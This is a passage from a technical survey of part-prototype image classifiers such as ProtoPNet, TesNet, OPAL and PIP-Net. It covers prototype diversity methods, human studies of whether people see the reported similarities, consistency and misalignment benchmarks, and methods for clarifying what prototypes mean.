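Donnelly and colleagues used a soft penalty in Deformable ProtoPNet. The model divides each prototype into four or nine smaller parts that can move relative to each other, so a prototype can match a bird with its head turned or its wings spread. A small network predicts from the photograph how far to move each part. The score is the sum of the parts' similarities at their new positions, and projection places all the parts of a prototype on the same training photograph.

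Without a penalty, the moving parts often duplicated each other. Donnelly and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to all the parts of a class together. If a species has ten prototypes of four parts each, the penalty pushes all 40 parts towards right angles to one another. They did not report how much duplication remained. Accuracy with the ResNet-50 backbone was 86.4% with or without the penalty, so the classifier did not need distinct parts. A version with fixed parts and the penalty also reached 86.4%, so the classifier did not need moving parts either.

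Donnelly and colleagues still saw prototype parts matched to image regions with different meanings. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, a 2024 review, predicts that the extra constraints will complicate training and that the more complex explanations will be harder to read.

### Prototypes on the Stiefel manifold

Jia and colleagues replace the soft penalty with a hard constraint in a network called AMP. The prototypes of a class form the columns of a matrix U that must satisfy UᵀU = I, so every column has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the method restores the right angles between columns, much as in the two-dimensional example.

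AMP also learns how many prototypes each class needs. Each class starts with ten, and each prototype k has a weight σ_k that cannot be negative. A training step updates the weight to

max(σ_k − η · gradient − ηλ, 0)

where η is the step size, the gradient comes from the classification loss and λ sets a constant pull towards zero. A prototype that doesn't improve classification enough drops to a weight of exactly 0 and disappears from the explanation. Most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes and most car photographs with four.

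Making the prototypes orthogonal still doesn't determine what each one means. If all weights are 1, the total response to a patch f is Σ_k (u_k · f)². For f = (0.6, 0.8) and prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the responses are 0.36 and 0.64. Rotating both prototypes by 45 degrees changes the responses to 0.98 and 0.02. The total is 1 in both cases, but the explanation changes from two moderate matches to one strong match. The same ambiguity allowed SENN's concepts to mix slant with thickness.

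AMP guarantees that its prototypes point in different directions in latent space, but two prototypes can still respond to the same place in a photograph. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and add two penalties on the prototypes' heat maps. One encourages each prototype to respond in a small area, and the other discourages two prototypes from responding in the same place. Both penalties are soft, so they don't guarantee that the places will differ.

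Removing each component from the bird network had these effects:

| Version of AMP | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 76.8 |
| Without the Stiefel constraint | 85.2% | 65.0 |
| Without the penalty for spread-out responses | 87.0% | 73.2 |
| Without the penalty for overlap | 88.1% | 74.6 |

The hard constraint had the largest effect on both measures. But consistency only measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same part, so ten copies of a reliable wing prototype would score well despite having no diversity. The paper's only direct test of diversity had 50 people rate how distinct the highlighted regions were, and AMP did better than ProtoPNet and TesNet. The consistency scores are also hard to compare across papers, since ProtoPNet scores 56.0 in this paper and 28.3 in the comparison by Carretero and colleagues.

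### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright use the structure of the network to keep the prototypes different. Their design, DAPL, places a self-attention layer after the backbone. This layer recomputes each patch's features as a weighted average of information from all patches. It does this in parallel units called heads, each with its own learned weights. DAPL has ten heads and ten prototypes per species, and compares each prototype with the output of only one head. The total number of prototypes remains 2,000.

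Lin and Wright admit in the appendix that separate heads alone don't keep the prototypes distinct, so they add a loss that rewards a prototype for matching its own head better than prototypes assigned to other heads do. Self-attention also makes the matches harder to locate, because a patch's new features can contain information from anywhere in the photograph. A match on a bird's wing may partly depend on the bird's head.

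They propose two measures based on the labelled body parts. A prototype counts as representing a part if its response area covers more than 20% of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that represent at least one part with the share of parts that have at least one prototype. The other measure is

Diversity = 1 − (Redundancy + Imbalance) / 2

Redundancy is the average overlap between the response areas of prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. For example, four prototypes on four different parts have a Diversity of 1. If all four are on the wing but their areas don't overlap, Redundancy is 0 and Imbalance is 0.75, so Diversity is 0.625.

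All the networks in their bird comparison use the DenseNet-161 backbone:

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.7% |
| DAPL with foreground training | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.7% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.6% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.1% |

Diversity ignores prototypes that match no labelled part, so it needs to be read together with Coverage. This is why PixPNet, the pixel-grounded network from 2023, has the highest Diversity but the lowest Coverage.

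Foreground training penalises responses outside the bird, and it accounts for more than half of DAPL's gain in Diversity over ProtoPNet. Unlike ProtoPNet, it requires an outline of the bird in every training photograph. The gain was less reliable on a second dataset, which contains manipulated videos of faces. ProtoPNet's Diversity there was 0.312, and three versions of DAPL without foreground training scored 0.294, 0.315 and 0.378. For the version with foreground training, the paper gives 0.318 in a table and 0.442 in the text.

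### Orthogonal prototypes on the same part

OPAL, the network of Carretero and colleagues, goes furthest in fixing the geometry. It doesn't train the prototypes at all. With five prototypes for each of 200 species, it has a space of 1,000 dimensions and makes each prototype one of the coordinate axes. All 1,000 are therefore exactly orthogonal. The network classifies a photograph as follows:

1. The backbone and one added layer compute 1,000 numbers for each patch, one per prototype.
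2. A softmax turns each patch's numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the patch.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest share from any patch.
4. It scales the resulting list of 1,000 numbers to length 1 and chooses the species whose anchor is nearest.

A species' anchor is a fixed vector of length 1 that gives equal weight to its five prototypes, which rewards using all of them. With two prototypes per species, the anchor would be (0.71, 0.71). Evidence from only one prototype, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.71 to this anchor, compared with 1 for evidence of (0.71, 0.71). The softmax encourages the prototypes to match different locations, because five prototypes sharing one patch equally could get at most 0.2 each, while on separate patches each could get close to 1.

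Carretero and colleagues measure collapse by counting the different patches where a species' prototypes have their highest shares. For m prototypes,

Spatial Prototype Collapse = 1 − (number of different patches − 1) / (m − 1)

With five prototypes, the score is 0 if all five choose different patches, 0.75 if they choose only two, and 1 if they all choose the same one. Carretero and colleagues then removed the softmax but kept the orthogonal axes, which directly tests whether orthogonality is enough. The scores below are percentages:

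| Dataset | Collapse without softmax | Collapse with softmax | Accuracy without softmax | Accuracy with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3 | 1.7 | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2 | 1.0 | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dog breeds | 93.6 | 4.9 | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 | 94.0% | 96.1% |

So even perfectly orthogonal prototypes collapsed onto the same few patches. The collapsed networks were slightly more accurate on the two pet datasets, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are different.

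Two orthogonal prototypes can still match the same patch best. Suppose the features of a wing patch are (0.7, 0.7) and those of a head patch are (0.5, 0.2). The prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both match the wing best, with a score of 0.7, because orthogonality constrains the angle between the prototypes but not how the backbone represents a wing. The ProtoPShare study suggests the opposite problem, since people often found prototypes that were far apart in latent space more alike than those that were close together.

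Different patches don't guarantee different meanings either, since OPAL's measure would count two neighbouring patches as distinct even if both showed the same wing. OPAL's consistency score on birds is 50.5, above ProtoPNet's 28.3 but far from perfect. Adding prototypes can also make the explanation worse. With ten prototypes per species, some began to respond to background. Accuracy on birds was 81.3% with one prototype per species, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten.

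The measure can also be too strict. If one prototype responds to the colour of a wing and another to its stripes, both would match the same patch and count as collapsed, although a birdwatcher might use both properties to identify the bird.

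## Whether people see the similarity the network reports, 2021 to 2025

A part-prototype network's explanation makes sense only if its comparison of feature vectors agrees with a person's comparison of the two pictures. A person who can't see why two patches match can't find the reason in the feature vectors either, because nobody can read them. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) propose that a ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They tested this condition on the bird photographs and found that the network can match patches that look different to a human and fail to match patches that look alike. They call this mismatch a semantic gap between latent space and the images themselves.

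### Noise and compression

If two patches look similar to the network, they should look similar to a person. To break this half of the condition, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched in a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. If S is the set of grid cells where the prototype matched and T is the set of target cells, the search maximises

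average similarity over T − average similarity over S

while changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can't see such a change. In one example, the network matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received before, and still named the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the trick on 200 photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to a different patch. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

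The network should also give high similarity scores to patches that look similar to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression at 20% quality, which people barely notice. They compressed all the photographs of 100 species, chosen at random from the 200, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. When they gave the networks the uncompressed originals of test photographs from those 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest.

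Accuracy fell too, from between 80.2% and 82.1% on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set to between 44.8% and 49.6% on the originals. The photographs of half the species are the same in both test sets, so the whole loss comes from the other half. If the ResNet-18 network classified about 80% of the unchanged photographs correctly, it must have classified only about 9% of the others correctly once they were shown without the added compression. The network had learned to recognise the compression, but its explanations did not show this. A prototype from a compressed photograph of a head still looks like a head, so a user would assume that the head's shape or colour mattered.

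Compressing random training images from every species mostly solved this problem. Accuracy was between 74.6% and 77.7% on both test sets, and the scores were much steadier, though they still varied somewhat.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful. They find the result with crafted noise "not overly surprising", since noise and compression were already known weaknesses of neural networks. They consider the JPEG result more relevant in practice, because people often collect training images from several sources with different cameras or scanners. A user can see that a bird's stomach is not a head, but a wrong match is much harder to notice in medical images, where the user may be hoping to learn something new from the network.

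### HIVE

These experiments involved no human participants, so Hoffmann and colleagues judged for themselves what a person would see as similar. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, GradCAM (a post hoc method that marks important regions of an image) and BagNet (a network that adds up evidence from small regions).

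In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for the network's four highest-scoring species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues left out the species names to make people rely on the explanations. The results for birds were:

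| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations misled people least often, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, so it doesn't measure whether people can catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues repeated the distinction task with misclassified photographs for GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM's 71.2% fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. The researchers did not repeat the task this way for the prototype networks, whose explanations take much longer to read.

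Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched region, on a scale from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant, and they conclude that there is a gap between human and network similarity here as well. But they treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, probably because they compared the ratings with each prototype's rank, where 1 is the best match. The p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what ten data points would produce, too few for even a correlation of −0.6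 to be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore too weak to establish a gap, and −0.52 could even reflect moderate agreement.

### The "Guess who?" study and a larger comparison

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues asked whether prototypes help people assess a network, framing the question as a game of "Guess who?". Their user study indicated that people did not find many of the learned prototypes useful for understanding.

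Their own inspection suggests why. They trained a ProtoPNet on 30 very different classes from ImageNet, and it reached 97.0% accuracy. Yet one of its snowmobile prototypes, which showed skis, matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles in test photographs. The network could recognize a snowmobile without distinguishing skis from tracks, because both are good evidence for one. Small changes to a photograph also affected the matches. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three best-matching prototypes came from other species. The same crop didn't change ProtoTree's path through its tree.

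The broadest of these human studies is by Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They tested six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives, again with participants from Mechanical Turk. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions. The study had three parts:

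- **Is the prototype understandable?** Participants saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the object. They could also answer "both" or "none".
- **Does the match look similar?** Participants saw two pairs, each made up of a prototype and its matched region, and chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept, again with "both" and "none" as options.
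- **Can people predict the network's answer?** Participants saw a photograph's ten strongest prototypes with their relative scores and class numbers, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

SPARROW, one of the six networks, is a ProtoPNet with extra loss terms for more distinct and coherent prototypes.

| Network | Prototype understandable | Match looks similar | Answer predicted correctly |
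|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted fewer than half of each network's matches. This is much stronger evidence of a semantic gap than the correlations in HIVE, because it rests on 1,984 comparisons and holds for all six designs. People understood nearly all of TesNet's prototypes and still rejected most of its matches, so unclear prototypes alone don't explain the low acceptance.

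Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards only correct answers. A network gets the right answer whenever a photograph is closer to the correct class's prototype than to the others, even if the photograph isn't close to any of them. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only one prototype for each of the seven groups of animals, but those prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

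ProtoPool's result complicates the case for small sets of prototypes. ProtoPool has only 202 prototypes for the birds, but each belongs to several species, and the network relies on many of them at once. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only a photograph's ten strongest prototypes, ProtoPool gave the same answer as before for 12% of photographs. With 100 prototypes, the figure rose to 39%. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet gave the same answer for most photographs with only ten.

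### How fair the objections to HIVE are

Davoodi and colleagues designed their study partly in response to HIVE, which they criticise on several points. They are right that it covered only two prototype networks and one dataset of prototype explanations. They also object to the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around a match, which can cover much more than the area that responded. In one of their examples, the response was on the background but the rectangle included part of the object. They traced the area of strong response instead, which shows a match better, although ProtoPNet's designers chose to show users the rectangles.

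Another complaint is that people interpret fine-grained ratings differently. This could weaken the similarity correlations, but participants in the distinction task make a choice, so that task doesn't depend on ratings. The ratings were also fairly coherent. In the supplementary material for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues report that participants gave ProtoPNet's prototypes an average of 2.9 out of 4 for species they thought were correct, and about 2.0 for species they rejected.

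Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE judged prototypes by whether people picked the right species, although the participants may have known little about birds. Kim and colleagues had chosen birds and hidden their names so that prior knowledge would not help. The objection still has some force, because a low score may mean that the birds are hard to tell apart even with good prototypes.

The last objection is that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the network's actual procedure. Hiding the scores would be a flaw in a study of whether people can follow the calculation. But a study of whether people see the similarity has to hide them, because participants could otherwise repeat the network's judgement.

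The prediction test by Davoodi and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Its instructions told participants to look at the class numbers, and they could usually answer correctly by choosing the number with the most high scores, without looking at the pictures. The test also included only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. ProtoPNet's 96.0% therefore shows only that people can follow its arithmetic.

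### Consistency and stability scores

Human studies are slow, expensive and hard to repeat for every new network. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Huang, Xue and colleagues replaced the participants with the bird dataset's part labels, which mark the positions of 15 body parts.

For each photograph x, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where prototype j responds most strongly. They then write down a list o_j(x) with 15 entries, one per body part. An entry is 1 if the part is inside the box and 0 if it is not. Averaging these lists over all the test photographs of the prototype's species gives a_j, which contains the share of photographs in which each part was inside the box. The prototype counts as consistent if the largest share is at least 0.8:

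Consistency = (1/M) Σ_j 1[max(a_j) ≥ 0.8]

Here M is the number of prototypes, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the beak in nine of ten photographs, but not if the box contains the beak in five and the tail in the other five.

The stability score measures how often the list stays the same after adding random noise ξ to the photograph:

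Stability = (1/M) Σ_j (share of photographs for which o_j(x) = o_j(x + ξ))

With a ResNet-34 backbone, Huang and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |

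About 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed to match the same body part reliably. Its consistency score ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 across five backbones. Based on these results, Huang and colleagues warn against judging a network by a few attractive examples.

More accurate networks generally had higher scores, and within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify. Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict. But accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency, since ProtoTree, using a ResNet-50 trained on nature photographs, reached 82.2% accuracy with a consistency score of only 16.4.

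Both formulas can also give misleading results. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224 photograph, and several labelled parts are close together on the head, so a prototype near the head passes easily. Stability requires the whole list to stay the same, so a slight shift that moves one label out of the box counts as a failure. But a prototype that always matches empty sky counts as perfectly stable, because its list contains only zeros before and after the noise.

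The scores agree only partly with what people saw. TesNet comes first in both. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency, although participants in the study by Davoodi and colleagues understood almost 90% of its prototypes. This is possible because a prototype that clearly shows a wing can still match a beak in the next photograph. ProtoPNet's result is harder to explain, since it came second in the human study for similar-looking matches but scored poorly on consistency. The human study used different datasets and a different backbone. It also showed only the prototypes that mattered most for a prediction, whereas the consistency score counts all prototypes equally.

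### Pixels outside the box

The tests so far depend on ProtoPNet locating the match correctly. ProtoPNet does this by enlarging its 7-by-7 grid to the size of the photograph, which treats each cell as describing only its own square of 32 by 32 pixels. But a typical layer of the backbone computes a cell's new features from the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, so a cell depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one such layer and 5 by 5 after two. This area grows faster as the backbone shrinks the grid. After the grid has been halved four times, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, and each further 3-by-3 layer widens the area by 16 pixels on each side. By the last layer, a cell can depend on most of the photograph, including background far outside the box.

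Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. They take the prototype p with the strongest response to a photograph and draw the box B around the top 10% of its response map. Leaving the pixels inside the box untouched, they alter those outside it in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the prototype's response. If the box really contained the evidence, nothing would change. Let g and g′ be the strongest response of p before and after, and B′ the new box. The benchmark reports three averages over the test photographs:

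- Location change: PLC = 1 − |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|, which is 0 if the box stays in place and 1 if the old and new boxes don't overlap.
- Activation change: PAC = (g − g′) / g, the relative drop in the response.
- Rank change: PRC, the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that respond more strongly than p.

The results on birds with a ResNet-34 backbone were:

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
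|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

Every network depended on pixels outside the box. In ProtoPNet, the best-matching prototype lost almost a quarter of its score and fell behind more than 13 prototypes of other species, even though the part of the bird shown to the user had not changed. The box itself usually moved less. A location change of 24% means that two boxes of equal size share about 86% of their area.

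A VGG-16 backbone, in which each cell depends on a smaller area, reduced ProtoPNet's activation change to 7.0%. With ResNet-34 on cars, the change was 28.4%.

TesNet's advantage comes partly from how it computes similarity. Sacha and colleagues removed the loss terms that keep its prototypes orthogonal and its classes apart, and it remained just as robust. They suspect that the robustness comes from its similarity function, which projects a patch's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score changes steeply near an exact match. If the squared distance rises from 0.020 to 0.052, the score falls from 3.93 to 3.01, about 23%, even though the patch is still very close to the prototype. Activation changes are therefore not fully comparable between the two networks. ProtoPNet also does worse on rank change, which is a fairer comparison.

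Like the head-on-stomach experiment, this benchmark tests the worst case, and an ordinary change of background may have a much smaller effect. Training can also reduce the dependence. Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with parts of the images hidden and penalised responses that changed when they masked everything outside the box. The network's activation change fell to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed the same.

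### Whether the prototypes shown are enough

Suppose that every match looks right and depends only on the pixels in its box. A user who sees just the strongest few prototypes could still get a misleading explanation, because the others also count towards the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, with these weights and scores for one photograph:

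| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 |

The total is 47 for the emperor and 115 for the royal penguin, so the network classifies the bird as a royal. If it shows only its strongest prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. In a second photograph, the emperor's beak scores 6 and the neck patch 7, while the other scores stay the same. The royal's beak is still the strongest match, so the explanation is identical. But the totals are now 137 for the emperor and 115 for the royal, so the network classifies the bird as an emperor.

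Soria and colleagues call an explanation abductive if every input that fits it must receive the same prediction. They build one by adding prototypes in order of their scores and checking the worst case after each step. The check keeps the scores of the prototypes already shown fixed. Each prototype not yet shown could have any score from 0 up to the lowest one shown, so the check gives it the value in this range that most favours a rival class. The method stops when the predicted class wins against every rival.

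In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. The royal's beak scores 8 and the emperor's neck patch is next with 3, so all the others can score at most 3. In the worst case for the royal, the emperor's beak and the black back score 3 and the royal's crest scores 0. The emperor then gets 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81, and the royal gets 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 95, which is still higher. The explanation needs the second prototype, even though it is evidence for the wrong species, because its low score shows that the evidence for an emperor is weak.

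Real networks need far more. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation was:

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
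| Cats and dogs | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A user is usually shown ten prototypes for a bird but would need more than 200 to be certain of the prediction. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading in this sense, and that explanations large enough to guarantee the prediction are too large for a person to use. The averages alone don't prove that nearly all the explanations are misleading, particularly for correctly classified cars, where the average of 12.3 prototypes needed is close to the usual ten.

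They also tried a more detailed explanation, which lists distances between individual patches and prototypes. One known distance limits others. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, about six or seven such distances were enough for a correct prediction. On birds, a correct prediction took 671 on average, and a wrong one took all 98,000. Wrong predictions needed larger explanations on every dataset where the researchers had examples, so they suggest that a large explanation could warn users that the prediction is uncertain.

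The guarantee is very strict, which partly explains these numbers. The worst case may combine scores that no real photograph would produce, such as hundreds of bird prototypes that all match almost as well as the tenth best. Davoodi and colleagues ran an easier test. They removed all but ten prototypes and checked whether the network's answer for the same photograph changed. For most photographs, ProtoPNet's answer stayed the same. Ten prototypes are often enough to reproduce ProtoPNet's answer for a given bird, but a user can't tell from them which other birds would get the same answer.

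## Making the meaning of a prototype clear, 2020 to 2026

Suppose a network classifies a bird by matching its red wing to a stored patch of another red wing. The match could depend on colour, wing outline, feather texture or the patch's position on the bird, and the pictures and score don't show which of these matter. If a user thinks the prototype means "red" but the network compares outlines, the user will expect a red tail to match and a brown wing not to, and will be wrong both times. Some of the semantic gap may therefore come from people misreading prototypes that the network uses consistently.

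### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter one property of a photograph and measure how far its similarity to a prototype falls. They alter five properties:

- **Hue.** They shift all the colours, which can turn a blue bird purple.
- **Saturation.** They average the photograph with a grey copy of itself.
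- **Contrast.** They blend every pixel with the photograph's average grey.
- **Shape.** They move the pixels along a wave, which bends the outlines.
- **Texture.** They smooth away fine detail with a filter for removing noise.

Changing one property more strongly than the others would make that property look more important, so all five changes were adjusted to move the features by the same average distance in latent space.

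If the similarity is g before the change and ĝ afterwards, the importance of the property is g − ĝ. Suppose the red wing scores 4.0 originally, 1.5 with a different hue and 3.8 with a bent outline. Hue then has an importance of 2.5 and shape 0.2, so the match depends mainly on hue. To score a property for the prototype overall, Nauta and colleagues average its importance over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original similarity. The weighting keeps photographs without a red wing from hiding the effect. If a second photograph scores 0.2 whatever its hue, the plain average importance of hue falls to 1.25, but the weighted average is 2.38.

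The scores corrected some natural misreadings of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes. For a prototype showing red webbed feet, hue mattered much more than shape, and the closest matches from other species also had red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds, because it represents the dark and light stripes around the eye.

Nauta and colleagues did not test the scores on users, arguing that people cannot say what a network responds to. That is a good reason not to ask people whether the scores are correct, but an experiment could still test whether the scores help people predict which patches will match. The paper's statistical check is also puzzling. It concludes that importance scores from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, yet it gives p-values below 3.5⁻¹¹, or about one in a million, which would indicate a clear difference.

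The five changes also overlap. For example, smoothing the feathers can soften the outline of the wing. Even with a correct score, a user may know that texture matters but not which texture.

### Several patches for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype, so that people can see what the patches have in common. For example, someone who sees a red wing, a red tail and a red crest side by side will probably conclude that they share a colour. The paper's method, ProtoConcepts, can modify ProtoPNet, TesNet or ProtoPool.

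ProtoPNet's projection makes each prototype identical to one patch, so any other patch is only an approximate example of it. ProtoConcepts turns the prototype from a point into a ball with a centre c and a size r, and gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity score. If d is a patch's distance from the centre, the score is

s = min( log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), log((r + 1)/(r + ε)) )

With r = 0.5, patches at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.4 both score 1.10, while a patch at a squared distance of 1 is outside the ball and scores 0.69. In ProtoPNet, the first two would score 3.93 and 1.25. Since all patches inside the ball get the same score, any of them can illustrate the prototype, and projection is unnecessary.

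One loss term pulls patches of each training image towards several prototypes of its class instead of only the nearest, which helps to fill the balls. Another penalises large balls. After training, the method removes balls that contain no training patches. The starting size strongly affects how many balls remain and how accurate the model is. In a ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting size of 4.0 left only 61 balls with patches, and accuracy was 81.5% after removing the empty ones. A starting size of 4.5 left 188 and gave an accuracy of 85.2%. With very large balls, every prototype would remain, but some balls could contain patches with little in common.

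With suitable sizes, ProtoConcepts loses little accuracy. In nine comparisons on bird images, the modified networks scored between 0.9 percentage points lower and 1.2 points higher than the originals.

Ma and colleagues then tested the explanations on people, using a task similar to HIVE's. Participants saw the prototypes for a network's two most probable species, without the probabilities, and had to choose which one the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which is about the same as guessing. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), so the extra patches helped. The study did not ask participants what they thought the prototypes meant.

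### PIP-Net

Showing more patches can reveal that a prototype mixes two things, but it can't separate them. In 2023, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues argued in *PIP-Net* that such mixtures come from how earlier networks are trained. In their example, clip-art pictures belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to another if they contain neither. A person would want separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, since they look nothing alike. But ProtoPNet and ProtoTree train images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype that matches both and still classify the pictures correctly.

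PIP-Net therefore begins by learning prototypes without class labels. It has no separate prototype vectors. Each of the D numbers that the backbone computes for a patch is the activation of one prototype. The network classifies an image in four steps:

1. The backbone computes a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 patches, which is finer than ProtoPNet's 7 by 7.
2. As in OPAL, a softmax divides each patch into shares for the prototypes. Ideally, one prototype gets the whole patch.
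3. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest share from any patch. This presence score p_d lies between 0 and 1.
4. The score of class k is Σ_d p_d ω_dk, where the weights ω_dk are never negative.

For pretraining, the network receives two altered views of each image, for example with different colours or brightness. Nauta and colleagues choose alterations after which a person would still consider the views similar. If z′ and z″ are the shares for the same patch in the two views, the alignment loss is the average over all patches of

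−log(z′ · z″)

With two prototypes, the loss is 0 if a patch's shares are (1, 0) in both views. The loss is 1.71 if the shares are (0.9, 0.1) in one view and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, so the network learns to assign the patch to the same prototype in both. The loss is still 0.69 if the shares are (0.5, 0.5) in both views, so the network also learns to choose one prototype instead of dividing the patch between two.

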